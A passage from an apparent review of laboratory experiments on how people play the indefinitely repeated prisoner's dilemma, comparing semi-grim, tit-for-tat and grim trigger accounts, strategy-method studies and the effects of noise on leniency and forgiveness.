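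Breitmoser therefore had an explanation for why first-round cooperation becomes common near the risk-dominance threshold. In his data, it reached 50 per cent almost exactly at the threshold. His estimates of individual strategies also fitted this explanation. Near the threshold about half the subjects played semi-grim, and far above it almost everyone did. Always defect and grim trigger were more common below it.

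Other parts of the theory fit the data less well. Average cooperation rates followed the semi-grim pattern even in games where no semi-grim equilibrium exists. To choose among multiple equilibria, Breitmoser assumed that players make small random errors, which are less likely the more they lower the player's payoff. In the selected equilibrium, players must cooperate less often after mutual cooperation as δ rises, because otherwise cooperating would become strictly better than defecting. People in the experiments instead cooperated more often as δ rose.

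People seem to reciprocate after a mixed result, though much less than tit-for-tat requires, so the claim of no reciprocity is also too strong. In 13 of 17 treatments, subjects who had just exploited their partner and those who had just been exploited didn't differ significantly in how often they cooperated. The four exceptions all came from Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, which supplied just over half the choices and so had the best chance of revealing a difference. There, subjects who had just exploited their partner were 11 to 22 percentage points more likely to cooperate than those who had just been exploited. The estimated difference was in this direction in 16 of the 17 treatments. If the true rates were equal, such a lopsided count would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

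### Three types of player in 12 experiments

Backhaus and Breitmoser repeated the analysis on the 12 experiments in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, partly to address the suspicion that the first four had been a lucky choice, and found the same pattern. In the pooled second halves, people cooperated 5 percentage points more often after exploiting a partner than after being exploited, but this difference was no longer significant after correcting for multiple tests.

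Their main argument is based on how often people cooperate after a round in which they cooperated and their partner defected. They do so about a third of the time, although always defect, tit-for-tat, suspicious tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift all prescribe defection. Only an unconditional cooperator or a lenient player would cooperate, and estimates based on fixed rules usually find few of either in games without noise.

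Backhaus and Breitmoser looked at the 448 experienced subjects who had cooperated while their partner defected at least five times. They tested whether each person's cooperation rate in the next round differed significantly from a coin toss, using a lenient standard that five identical choices out of five would meet. Only 31 per cent of the subjects met it, compared with 92 per cent after mutual cooperation and 90 per cent after mutual defection. A tit-for-tat player who makes a mistake 5 per cent of the time has a 77 per cent chance of defecting all five times, so most of these 448 people can't have been following such a rule.

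They may not be typical, however. A grim player faces this situation at most once per match, since they never cooperate again, while a forgiving player can face it several times. The sample therefore probably contains a larger share of forgiving people than the experiments as a whole.

To compare whole populations, Backhaus and Breitmoser gave each model a score that penalises it for extra estimated values and for failing to sort subjects clearly into types. They deliberately favoured fixed rules. In each of the 32 treatments they tried 27 models, with different lists of rules and different assumptions about whether people switch rules between matches, and kept the best. This amounts to choosing the best of 27³², or about 10⁴⁶, combinations, and they didn't penalise the choice. Lower scores are better:

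| Model | First halves of sessions | Second halves of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Five fixed rules | 26,371 | 23,117 |
| Best combination of fixed rules for each treatment | 24,919 | 22,070 |
| Always defect and two semi-grim types, with probabilities set in advance | 24,205 | 21,739 |
| Always defect and two semi-grim types, with probabilities estimated for each treatment | 24,201 | 20,545 |

Even semi-grim with the rounded probabilities 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 did better than the best fixed rules, although its lead wasn't statistically significant in the second halves. Estimating the probabilities made little difference for inexperienced players but a large difference for experienced ones, so people seem to adapt somewhat as they learn.

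The favoured model has three types of player. *Defectors* almost always defect. *Cautious cooperators* and *strong cooperators* respond to the last round in the same way but differ in round 1, when cautious cooperators cooperate between 20 and 50 per cent of the time, and strong cooperators do so more than 90 per cent of the time in most treatments. Cautious cooperators open a match much as they respond to a mixed result, as if unsure what their partner will do.

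The population shares of these three types change in an orderly way. As δ rises towards the risk-dominance threshold, cooperators replace defectors, and as it rises further, strong cooperators come to outnumber cautious ones. This is an advantage over the estimated shares of tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which vary erratically from game to game. But the types' responses are hard to justify as a way of earning money. Expected payoffs predict first-round cooperation well but predict later moves poorly. The cooperating types even cooperate after mixed results in games where no belief about the partner could make cooperation profitable.

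Some of the evidence depends more on the method. When Backhaus and Breitmoser assigned each subject to the best-fitting rule, 61 per cent were semi-grim, 21 per cent always defected, 8 per cent played tit-for-tat and 5 per cent played grim trigger. They assumed that people who follow fixed rules make mistakes 1 per cent of the time. With an error rate of 3 per cent, the semi-grim share fell to 52 per cent.

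For example, suppose someone faces ten mixed results, five of each kind, and departs from tit-for-tat once in each group of five. With a 1 per cent error rate, these ten choices are about four times as likely under semi-grim as under tit-for-tat. With a 3 per cent error rate, they are 1.7 times as likely under tit-for-tat as under semi-grim, and with 10 per cent, more than 10 times as likely. The comparison of scores avoids this problem because its error rate is estimated from the data.

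That comparison is also limited because its fixed rules assume that mistakes are equally likely after every result. A tit-for-tat player who makes few mistakes after mutual cooperation and many after a confusing mixed result would therefore count as evidence for chance. Backhaus and Breitmoser compare semi-grim to descriptions of other games in which players seem to randomise, without claiming that people actually choose at random. Each choice may be deliberate, but an observer can only state its probability.

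The two semi-grim types are also a compromise across experiments. A model with three cooperating types and unrestricted probabilities scored better in the second halves of the two largest experiments, both by Dal Bó and Fréchette. In the experiment by Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, which has many small treatments, the penalty for estimating so many probabilities outweighed the gain in fit. Semi-grim also doesn't fit the tit-for-tat group that Heller and Tubul found by clustering, at least not well, because its members usually reciprocated after a mixed result.

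### Do five fixed rules explain 84 per cent of play?

Evidence in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, however, seems to suggest that chance is unnecessary. Their analysis let people choose a different rule in each match but allowed no mistakes within a match. Five rules (always defect, always cooperate, grim trigger, tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat) fitted 84 per cent of play exactly, counting only matches of more than one round and leaving out each subject's first four.

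But in a short match, five rules allow for most of what a person could do. In a two-round match, if only the partner defected in round 1, cooperating next fits "always cooperate", and defecting fits tit-for-tat and grim trigger. If only the player defected, cooperating next fits suspicious tit-for-tat, and defecting fits "always defect". Either move therefore fits at least one rule after a mixed result. After mutual cooperation or mutual defection, only one move fits, but semi-grim players choose it about 90 per cent of the time anyway.

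A three-round match is only a slightly stricter test. If two people play semi-grim with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, each player's record exactly fits one of the five rules about 80 per cent of the time, whatever happened in round 1. With the average rates of experienced subjects, the figure is between 82 and 94 per cent, depending on the first round. Many matches are this short. Of those that get past round 1, three quarters end by round 3 when δ is 0.5, and 44 per cent when δ is 0.75.

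A semi-grim player has more chances to break all five rules in a longer match, but a constant defector follows one of them however long the match lasts. A mix of defectors and semi-grim players could therefore produce a figure close to 84 per cent, so we can't use that figure to settle the dispute.

The exact fit also depends on letting people change rules between matches. Backhaus and Breitmoser found that only 15.5 per cent of subjects followed a single one-round rule perfectly throughout, most of whom always defected. If the others did switch rules, they didn't do it at random. In the second halves of sessions, a model in which people draw a new fixed rule before every match fit far worse than one in which they keep the same rule (26,533 against 22,462, where lower is better). Anyone who explains the results by switching would have to explain why people switch when they do.

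Julian Romero and Yaroslav Rosokha tested the idea more directly by letting subjects write rules that randomise, and many did.

### Long matches and groups of strangers

Much longer matches give people more opportunity to show how they respond. In Brussels, Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments*, had 92 people play 100 rounds with the same partner, without telling them when the game would end. The payoffs were mild, with g and ℓ both 0.5. Another 96 people played the same game with a different partner each round. The counts give these cooperation rates:

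| Result of the last round | Same partner | New partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | 95% | 80% |
| Only the partner defected | 57% | 59% |
| Only the player defected | 33% | 15% |
| Mutual defection | 10% | 13% |

After rounds in which one player cooperated and the other defected, people tended to repeat their own last move, whereas tit-for-tat players would have switched. Semi-grim doesn't fit either, because it predicts similar cooperation rates whichever player defected, and the two rates were far apart.

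The second column helps to explain why. Someone who meets a new partner each round can't punish the person who has just defected. The gap between 59 and 15 per cent probably arises because people who cooperated last round are more cooperative in general. The same effect is present in any average taken across people. It raises the cooperation rate after only the partner defected and lowers it after only the player defected, so it can hide reciprocity and may explain some of the apparent lack of it in short matches.

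With fixed partners, a few lopsided pairs can also have a large effect on the average rate of cooperation after a partner's defection. Montero-Porras and colleagues divided the 92 players into 30 who mostly experienced mutual cooperation, 30 who mostly experienced mutual defection and 32 with mixed experiences. The last group included people who kept cooperating while their partners exploited them. One such player can add dozens of cases of cooperation after defection to the average.

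Many players were still exploring in the first 25 rounds and settled down later. One pair defected together from round 26 to round 75, then cooperated for the last 25 rounds. Most laboratory matches end long before round 25, so some of their apparent randomness could come from players still learning how a partner responds. But subjects in experiments with short matches play many of them, and the semi-grim pattern persists in the second halves of sessions.

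Montero-Porras and colleagues describe one successful group of cooperators as similar to tit-for-tat and another as similar to win-stay lose-shift. The second label is doubtful, and "forgiving" fits that group better. In their model of the group's early rounds, players cooperated about 70 per cent of the time after only the partner had defected, when a win-stay lose-shift player would defect. They cooperated at most 38 per cent of the time after mutual defection, when a win-stay lose-shift player would cooperate.

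Gabriele Camera, Marco Casari and Maria Bigoni found a similar gap between groups and individuals in *Cooperative strategies in anonymous economies* (2012). Members of each group repeatedly played in new, anonymous pairs. Grim trigger described the groups' overall behaviour well but individual behaviour badly. People differed from each other throughout the experiment, and experience didn't help them coordinate on a cooperative strategy. Systematic defectors didn't drive out systematic cooperators. If a defection makes only some members stop cooperating for good, the group's cooperation rate falls and stays down, so the group can appear to follow grim trigger even though other members carry on cooperating or had been defecting all along.

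## Strategies that subjects write down themselves

A subject who cooperates a third of the time after being exploited may be following a complicated rule, switching between simple ones or deciding on the spot. Their moves alone don't show which. To find out, an experimenter can ask subjects to write down their whole rule in advance and have a computer play it for money. Economists call this the strategy method. Reinhard Selten used it in 1967, when he asked people who had played a game about competing firms to design strategies for it.

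A written strategy covers situations that never come up in play, so a researcher can tell tit-for-tat from grim trigger even if nobody defects.

### From playing to planning

In their 2019 experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette had subjects play ordinary matches for 20 minutes. For the next 20 minutes, subjects also wrote a plan by answering five questions about what to choose in round 1 and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. They still made every move themselves, and after each match they saw their moves beside the moves their plan prescribed, so they could revise the plan. Then the computer took over and played everyone's plan for about 15 matches. Subjects knew that the takeover could come in the middle of a match, which gave them a reason to keep the plan up to date.

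In one version, 246 subjects made a plan by answering five questions with two possible answers each, which allowed 32 different plans. Another 126 subjects could also pick from a menu of ready-made rules, some with a longer memory, such as lenient grim trigger and tit-for-two-tats.

Asking subjects to write down a strategy may change how they play, because they have to think about situations they might never have considered, and a single answer can determine many moves instead of one. Dal Bó and Fréchette could check for this because four of their five games were the same as in their 2011 experiment, where nobody wrote a plan. Overall cooperation differed by at most about 4 percentage points in each game, and none of the differences was significant. Using only the new sessions, they estimated that asking raised cooperation by 3 to 10 points, and the increase was significant in one game out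 of four.

The check is weaker for retaliation, which matters most for telling strategies apart. The estimated effects of asking subjects for their strategies on cooperation in round 2, when only the partner had defected in round 1, ranged from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 8, with standard errors of 6 to 15 points. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out that asking made people noticeably stricter or more lenient after a partner's defection.

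### What people wrote in five games

The first number in each cell is the percentage of written plans that followed the strategy. The second is the share that Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated from the moves the same subjects made themselves, using these six strategies as candidates.

| δ | g | Belief threshold p* | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Suspicious tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | Win-stay lose-shift |
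|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.57 | Never pays | 53 / 72 | 6 / 2 | 5 / 2 | 14 / 24 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 0.75 | 2.57 | 0.81 | 47 / 48 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 9 | 10 / 29 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.57 | 0.22 | 14 / 21 | 17 / 18 | 39 / 42 | 5 / 11 | 2 / 8 | 1 / 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 25 / 26 | 35 / 56 | 19 / 6 | 3 / 5 | 3 / 7 | 3 / 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 12 / 13 | 35 / 57 | 30 / 11 | 0 / 1 | 8 / 18 | 3 / 0 |

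With the less favourable payoffs, the share of plans that always defect hardly changes between δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75, then drops from 47 per cent at δ = 0.75 to 14 per cent at δ = 0.9. Cooperation becomes an equilibrium at δ = 0.72 and risk-dominant at δ = 0.82, so the large drop occurs where cooperation becomes risk-dominant. First-round choices follow the same pattern.

The share of subjects who wrote down unconditional defection slightly understates how many meant to defect throughout. At δ = 0.5 with the less favourable payoffs, 58 per cent of the subjects' last plans prescribed defection after every possible result. Another 12 per cent started with defection and prescribed cooperation only in situations that could never arise if the player followed the plan. For example, a player who defects first and then cooperates only after mutual cooperation will never cooperate.

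Cooperators also wrote different plans in different games. Grim trigger was at least as common as tit-for-tat in the four games with δ of 0.5 or 0.75, but at δ = 0.9 tit-for-tat was more than twice as common as grim trigger. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that people are less willing to start a long punishment when they expect many more rounds. Another possible reason is that, with the less favourable payoffs, a player facing tit-for-tat at δ = 0.75 earns more by alternating defection and cooperation than by cooperating steadily. At δ = 0.9, the two earn the same. Against grim trigger, alternating doesn't earn more than steady cooperation at either value.

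In two further sessions with δ = 0.95, 36 subjects could use the menu. Of these, 25 per cent chose tit-for-tat, 14 per cent chose lenient grim trigger and only 6 per cent chose ordinary grim trigger. In the menu sessions at δ = 0.9, 6 per cent chose the lenient version. Longer matches thus seem to make people more lenient as well as more forgiving, though only five subjects chose lenient grim trigger at δ = 0.95.

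Win-stay lose-shift was as rare in plans as in estimates from observed choices. Only 5 of the 372 subjects in the five main games had it as their last plan. Its rarity is unsurprising with the less favourable payoffs, where it can't sustain cooperation, but only about 3 per cent of plans used it even with the more favourable payoffs, where it can. The one exception is the δ = 0.95 sessions, where 4 of the 36 subjects chose it.

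Few subjects chose strategies with a long memory, even when the interface offered them. At δ = 0.9, about 85 per cent of the menu users chose a rule that depends on at most the previous round. Dal Bó and Fréchette then gave 38 new subjects a more flexible interface, in which plans could depend on the last two rounds, on past payoffs or on whether the round number was odd or even. The share among these subjects was 84 per cent. At δ = 0.95 it fell to 75 per cent, but no plan there used more than the last three rounds.

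### Checking the estimates against the plans

Because the same people wrote plans and made moves, the table also shows how accurate the estimation method is. Its estimates of the share playing always defect are close to the share in the written plans in four of the five games. In the fifth, the estimate is 72 per cent and the written share is 53 per cent, but the disguised defectors just described account for some of that gap. The method also divides everybody among six candidate strategies, although between 12 and 23 per cent of the written plans followed some other rule.

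The estimates for tit-for-tat and grim trigger, however, are far from the shares in the written plans. With the more favourable payoffs and δ = 0.75, 30 per cent of plans were tit-for-tat and 35 per cent were grim trigger, but the estimates are 11 and 57 per cent. The totals are similar (65 and 68 per cent), so the method correctly finds how many people cooperate conditionally but labels many forgiving ones as unforgiving. Strategies missing from the list of candidates can't explain this error. When Dal Bó and Fréchette kept only the moves of subjects whose current plan was on the list, tit-for-tat still made up 36 per cent of the plans but only 13 per cent of the estimate.

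Dal Bó and Fréchette simulated 1,000 experiments of the same size as each treatment, with players who followed a known rule except for random mistakes. The estimation method recovered each strategy's share to within a few percentage points. If real subjects had followed their plans with occasional slips, the estimate for tit-for-tat should therefore have been much closer. Some people who planned to forgive apparently didn't do so when they played.

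The estimates here also depend on the list of candidate strategies. Without suspicious tit-for-tat, the estimated share of always defect rises from 72 to 96 per cent in the least cooperative game, and from 48 to 74 per cent when δ is 0.75, because nearly all the suspicious reciprocators are then classified as relentless defectors. Estimates of relentless defection in unfavourable games therefore need to include suspicious tit-for-tat as a candidate.

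### Longer rules in longer matches

At δ = 0.95 a match lasts 20 rounds on average, which takes a long time to play by hand. *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Romero and Rosokha, 2017) therefore had the computer play 30 of the 60 planned matches using rules that subjects had written. Subjects had almost complete freedom in writing these rules. Each rule specifies a choice to make after a particular sequence of recent rounds, which can be any length. Subjects also specify an opening move and a default move for histories that no rule covers. If several rules fit, the computer applies the longest. Tit-for-tat takes four entries: open with cooperation, cooperate by default, defect after mutual defection, and defect after only the partner has defected.

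The payoffs were again g = 2.57 and ℓ = 1.86, which makes the belief threshold about 0.10. The analysis covers only the 82 of 116 Purdue University students who passed a quiz on the interface. Half the sessions introduced the rules in match 11 and half in match 21, so Romero and Rosokha could compare matches 11 to 20 with and without rules. Cooperation was 61 per cent with rules and 66 per cent without, and the difference wasn't significant.

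In some sessions, subjects went back to choosing their own moves after 30 matches in which they couldn't change the rules they had written. Their cooperation rate rose from 56 to 76 per cent. Romero and Rosokha attribute the rise to learning during those matches, but people may also cooperate more readily when they decide move by move than when they write a rule for every occasion. Only 26 people took part in the final stage because one of these sessions ran out of time.

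About 40 per cent of the rule sets behaved exactly like one of 20 well-known strategies. When Romero and Rosokha grouped the sets by how they would play against a wide range of move sequences, about three quarters fell into groups centred on tit-for-tat (30 per cent), grim trigger (21), always defect (12) and suspicious tit-for-tat (12). One-round strategies therefore seem to describe much of the subjects' behaviour, but 65 of the 82 subjects used a rule covering at least three rounds at some point, and rules longer than one round determined about a quarter of all moves.

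Some of these longer rules had a large effect. In matches 31 to 50, when the rules were locked, cooperation fell between the first four rounds and the last four, from 65 to 51 per cent in one half of the sessions and from 71 to 62 per cent in the other. Players who follow one-round strategies without mistakes have little reason to stop cooperating after a good start. But 40 of the 82 subjects had at some point written a rule to defect after at least two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation. Romero and Rosokha suggest that such a rule tests whether the partner can be exploited. Finding out is useful in a long match, but if the partner plays grim trigger, the test permanently ends cooperation.

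Two simulations support this explanation. When Romero and Rosokha let all 82 rule sets play each other, cooperation fell from 69 per cent in the first four rounds to 54 per cent in the last four. After they deleted every rule longer than one round, it fell only to 66 per cent. In the second simulation, they started with players who followed eight familiar strategies and gave a growing share of them a rule to defect after three rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation fell from 51 to 35 per cent, but the estimated strategy shares barely changed, while the estimated error rate rose from 5 to 9 per cent. The estimation method had counted deliberate defections as mistakes, so some of the apparent errors in earlier estimates may be people testing their partners.

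Romero and Rosokha also worked out which rule set would have earned the most against the others. The best one played much like grim trigger but ignored a defection in round 1, so it could establish cooperation with suspicious tit-for-tat players, whereas strict grim trigger stops cooperating with them after round 1. The worst one cooperated most of the time but punished only one defection in three, so others could exploit it. It also defected after four rounds of mutual cooperation, which disrupted cooperation that was working.

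### Plans that include chance

These plans allowed almost no randomisation. The menu in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment included an option to cooperate with one fixed probability in every round, regardless of what had happened before. But subjects who wanted to overlook a third of all defections couldn't specify that, so the plans couldn't settle the dispute over whether people randomise. In Romero and Rosokha's *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), subjects used a slider to set their chance of cooperating, from 0 to 100 per cent, for round 1 and for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The computer then drew a new random number each round to determine whether they cooperated.

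Of the 158 people recruited, 124 passed the quiz and played 60 matches at δ = 0.95 with the same payoffs as before. Subjects chose their own moves in the first ten matches and drafted their plans during the next ten. The computer then played the plans for 20 matches. Subjects then had up to ten minutes to revise their plans for the last 20.

The final plans of 83 of the 124 subjects used chance in a way that could affect play. Of the other 41 subjects, 37 (30 per cent of all subjects) had built exactly tit-for-tat, grim trigger or always defect, although the slider allowed about ten billion combinations. About another 25 per cent of all subjects had built something close to one of these three. An algorithm sorted similar plans into eight groups, and the table gives a typical plan from each. The last five columns show the percentage chance of cooperating.

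| Group | Subjects | Round 1 | After mutual cooperation | After only the partner defected | After only the player defected | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 27 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| Grim trigger | 24 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mixed tit-for-tat | 21 | 100 | 95 | 25 | 60 | 10 |
| Nearly the same chance every time | 16 | 44 | 42 | 35 | 41 | 32 |
| Always defect | 15 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
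| Mostly defect | 9 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mostly defect, uncertain opening | 8 | 48 | 77 | 11 | 39 | 3 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 3 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

"Two thirds use chance" is true but makes people sound more random than they were, because even a grim player who leaves the slider at 5 counts as using chance. Romero and Rosokha simulated matches between the final plans and found that plans in the tit-for-tat, grim, always defect and suspicious groups made the same move as their group's pure rule in 97 per cent of rounds.

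The slider may also have encouraged randomness, since 99 of its 101 positions involve chance. The plans could depend only on the previous round, so people who wanted to overlook a first defection but punish a second could only approximate this by choosing a middling probability. Romero and Rosokha therefore ran further sessions in which subjects first decided whether a rule should involve chance, and could refer to up to eight past rounds. The share of plans with chance fell from 67 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The randomness of the resulting moves roughly halved, which was significant. So part of the apparent randomness had been a substitute for memory, but about half the subjects still wanted some chance in their plans.

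One set of these sessions used δ = 0.75 instead of 0.95. The share of always defect rose from 11 to 35 per cent, and grim trigger became more common relative to tit-for-tat, as Dal Bó and Fréchette had found for shorter matches.

### How an estimate can find a strategy nobody wrote

The most common plan with substantial randomness was mixed tit-for-tat, in which players cooperate more often after exploiting their partner than after being exploited. A pure semi-grim plan instead uses the same intermediate probability of cooperation in both cases, with certain cooperation after mutual cooperation and certain defection after mutual defection. None of the 124 subjects wrote such a plan, and only 10 qualified when Romero and Rosokha allowed each probability to be off by up to 25 percentage points.

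They then ignored the written plans and estimated strategies from the moves alone, using the six types in Breitmoser's 2015 article. By this estimate, semi-grim was the most common strategy, at 35 per cent.

The moves in a typical match explain much of this. In the last 20 matches, about 80 per cent of rounds followed mutual cooperation or mutual defection, after which semi-grim prescribes the same moves as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The strategies differ only after one player has cooperated and the other has defected, and for those cases semi-grim has a probability of cooperating that can be adjusted to fit the data. Breitmoser's types also leave out round 1, so a single type can include both people who open with cooperation and people who open with defection. The plans that the procedure labelled semi-grim included pure grim trigger, a mild version of tit-for-tat and a plan that almost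 never cooperated.

A pure grim player can look semi-grim even though the list also contained a general version of grim trigger. That version also had an adjustable probability, which had been fitted to some fairly random players, leaving it with a 24 per cent chance of cooperating after anything except mutual cooperation. Suppose a real grim player is betrayed once and then defects 16 times in a row, the last 15 after mutual defection. The probability of this is 0.757¹⁶, or about 1 per cent, under the general grim type. It is 70 per cent under a semi-grim rule with a 30 per cent chance of cooperating after a mixed result and none after mutual defection. Semi-grim therefore fits this player much better, although its one distinctive prediction, that the player sometimes cooperates after a mixed result, is wrong.

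Such labels are also unstable. When Romero and Rosokha used Breitmoser's statistical procedure to drop two of the six types, the general grim type's probability fell from 24 to 2.5 per cent, and the type now described people whose strategies were close to grim trigger and always defect. Only two subjects belonged to it both before and after. The standard method with 20 pure strategies did better. It correctly identified tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defect as the most common strategies, although it counted people who played mixed tit-for-tat as playing ordinary tit-for-tat.

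This is a serious problem for estimates of semi-grim, but it doesn't refute the idea. The later model by Backhaus and Breitmoser includes round 1, so the objection about openings doesn't apply to it. Romero and Rosokha point out that with their payoffs and δ, the semi-grim equilibrium is close to grim trigger, which makes their game poorly suited to detecting it.

People's plans also seem to have been stricter than their spontaneous play. In the first ten matches, when subjects chose their own moves, they cooperated 35 per cent of the time after a round in which only their partner had defected. The rate fell to 27 per cent while they were drafting plans, and to 17 and then 12 per cent in the two locked stages. Romero and Rosokha offer three possible reasons: a written answer affects earnings in many rounds, people deliberate more when they write, and subjects may have been learning. Learning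 is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because experienced subjects in ordinary experiments still cooperate about a third of the time in this situation. The written plans may therefore differ from semi-grim partly because what people do when betrayed differs from what they think they should do.

### Movement towards three pure strategies

Most subjects who changed their plans during the break between the two locked stages made them less random. Of the 38 whose first locked plan involved no chance, only 8 changed it, compared with 67 of the 84 whose plan involved some chance. Among those who changed, 48 made their plan less random and 24 made it more random.

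Romero and Rosokha simulated tournaments in which all the subjects' plans played each other. Plans with less randomness generally earned more, and the grim trigger and tit-for-tat groups did best. The earnings of always defect varied widely between tournaments and were lower when matches happened to be longer.

Romero and Rosokha projected how plans would change in the long run by repeatedly applying the changes each person had made between match 11 and match 41, assuming that anyone with a similar plan would change it in the same way. In this projection, 31 per cent of plans ended near tit-for-tat, 30 per cent near grim trigger and 29 per cent at something that plays like always defect. The remaining 10 per cent cooperated at random at a constant rate. The direction of change is well supported, but the final shares are extrapolated from one round of revisions by 124 people. The simulated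 players also never respond to changes in the population, even though always defect might earn more or less than it did in the laboratory as other players became more predictable.

### Choosing from a list, and reading other people's rules

Choosing from a short list of strategies is much easier than writing rules. Gill and Rosokha (2024) used a list in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* because they also wanted to ask people what they expected others to choose. Before each of 25 matches at δ = 0.75, 394 students picked one of ten strategies and then watched it play. The list ran from always defect to always cooperate and included two lenient rules, tit-for-two-tats and lenient grim trigger. Each student faced one of three payoff levels for mutual cooperation. Gill and Rosokha (2026) reanalyse the same data in *Identifying level-k reasoning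 in repeated games*.

People's expectations changed with these payoffs and strongly predicted whether they cooperated. At the highest payoff for cooperation, Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 subjects, who played the ordinary way, had cooperated more as they gained experience, whereas cooperation among those who picked from the list stayed roughly level.

The computer also plays the chosen rule for subjects, so they can't make mistakes in carrying it out. Earlier research found that people with higher cognitive ability cooperate more successfully in this game, mainly because they make fewer such mistakes. Cognitive ability didn't predict cooperation among Gill and Rosokha's subjects, as you would expect if they couldn't make these mistakes.

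Players in an ordinary match have to guess their partner's rule from the partner's moves, just as researchers do. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, people recognised unconditional strategies, strategies that punish, and strategies that count rounds. The rules they proposed that didn't fit the moves tended to be more complicated than necessary and to include forgiveness and rewards for cooperation. A player who mistakes a grim partner for a forgiving one may think that a test defection is safe, and lose the partner's cooperation for the rest of the match.

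## Leniency and forgiveness when moves can go wrong

In the experiments described so far, players could be sure that a partner who defected had chosen to. People often can't be sure of this in everyday life, where a colleague who misses a deadline may be lazy or ill. Experimenters recreate this uncertainty by adding noise, a known chance that the computer reverses a player's intended move.

Noise changes which strategies earn the most. In one game, cooperating costs 2 points and gives the partner 8, and the continuation probability (δ) is 7/8. Without noise, two players who cooperate throughout expect 48 points each per match. If one move in eight goes wrong, two grim trigger players expect only about 20 points each, because the first mistake ends their cooperation for good. Two tit-for-tat players expect about 31. These figures come from *It's Payback Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues,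 2022). Two unconditional cooperators would expect 42.

Noise also produces the defections that researchers need to tell cooperative strategies apart. At this error rate, two players who mean to cooperate throughout an eight-round match make two mistakes between them on average, and only about 12 per cent of such pairs make none.

### An experiment with deliberate errors

Fudenberg and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind with 384 people at Harvard. Subjects played about eight to twelve matches each, always with a new partner, at δ = 7/8. In four treatments the error rate was 1/8 and the benefit of cooperation was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times its cost. Two further treatments kept the ratio of 4 and lowered the error rate to 1/16 or to zero. The computer told players when it had reversed their own move, but showed them only the move their partner ended up making, not the one their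 partner had intended. It also recorded all intended moves, so the researchers could classify people by them.

Fudenberg and colleagues measured leniency by counting how often, after both players had cooperated in every round until one defected, the other player cooperated in the next round. They measured forgiveness by counting how often subjects returned to cooperation if they had started by cooperating, had at some point cooperated while their partner defected, and had themselves defected in the previous round. The table gives the results for the last four matches of each session.

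| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Error rate | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 54% | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 75% | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 79% | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 76% | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 87% | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 83% | 78% | 42% | 19% |

(For leniency at a ratio of 1.5, the working paper gives 17 per cent in its text and 29 per cent in a table. Both are less than half the figures for the higher ratios.)

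The last three rows show the effect of noise with the payoffs held constant. Leniency was 42 per cent without errors, 77 per cent at an error rate of 1/16 and 66 per cent at 1/8. The increase from 42 to 77 was clearly significant, while the increase from 42 to 66 narrowly missed significance at the 5 per cent level. Earlier experiments without noise also support the conclusion that leniency is higher with noise, since leniency in their more cooperative games was between 13 and 42 per cent.

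People were more lenient at the lower error rate, which surprised Fudenberg and colleagues because a given defection should be less likely to be a mistake there. But by their estimates, 11 per cent of players followed uncooperative strategies at the lower rate (1/16), compared with 23 per cent at the higher one (1/8). If these players mean to defect in round 1 and everyone else means to cooperate, a defection in round 1 is a mistake 35 per cent of the time at the lower rate and 32 per cent at the higher one. Subjects therefore had about equally good reason to be lenient in both treatments.

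The forgiveness figures are harder to interpret because they include cases in which the partner was still defecting. A tit-for-tat player who keeps punishing a persistent defector counts as unforgiving in every round. The 18 to 33 per cent figures for the three more cooperative games with the highest error rate therefore probably understate how many people would forgive a partner who had started cooperating again.

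People also considered earlier moves when moves could go wrong. At both error rates, the partner's move two rounds earlier significantly affected a subject's choice after controlling for the last round, but it had no significant effect when there were no errors.

In a questionnaire after the experiment, many subjects wrote that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt after a first defection. They seem to have done so for strategic reasons rather than out of kindness. Subjects also played a dictator game, in which they decided how much money to give to a stranger, and those who gave more were no more likely to cooperate in situations that allowed leniency.

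### What people played and what it earned

Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the share of players using each strategy from the players' intended moves. They started with 20 candidate strategies and added several lenient ones after reading the questionnaires. Eleven strategies had a share significantly above zero in at least one treatment. In the table, the first number is the estimated percentage of players who used the strategy, and the second is the average points per match it would earn against that treatment's mix of players. All four treatments have an error rate of 1/8.

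| Strategy | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 2.5 | Ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 29 / 3.7 | 17 / 8.5 | 14 / 11.3 | 23 / 21.0 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 14 / 2.9 | 0 / 9.2 | 5 / 14.7 | 0 / 28.8 |
| Tit-for-tat | 19 / 2.4 | 6 / 8.7 | 9 / 14.6 | 7 / 29.0 |
| Tit-for-tat with two rounds of punishment | 6 / 2.9 | 7 / 8.6 | 2 / 13.6 | 3 / 27.1 |
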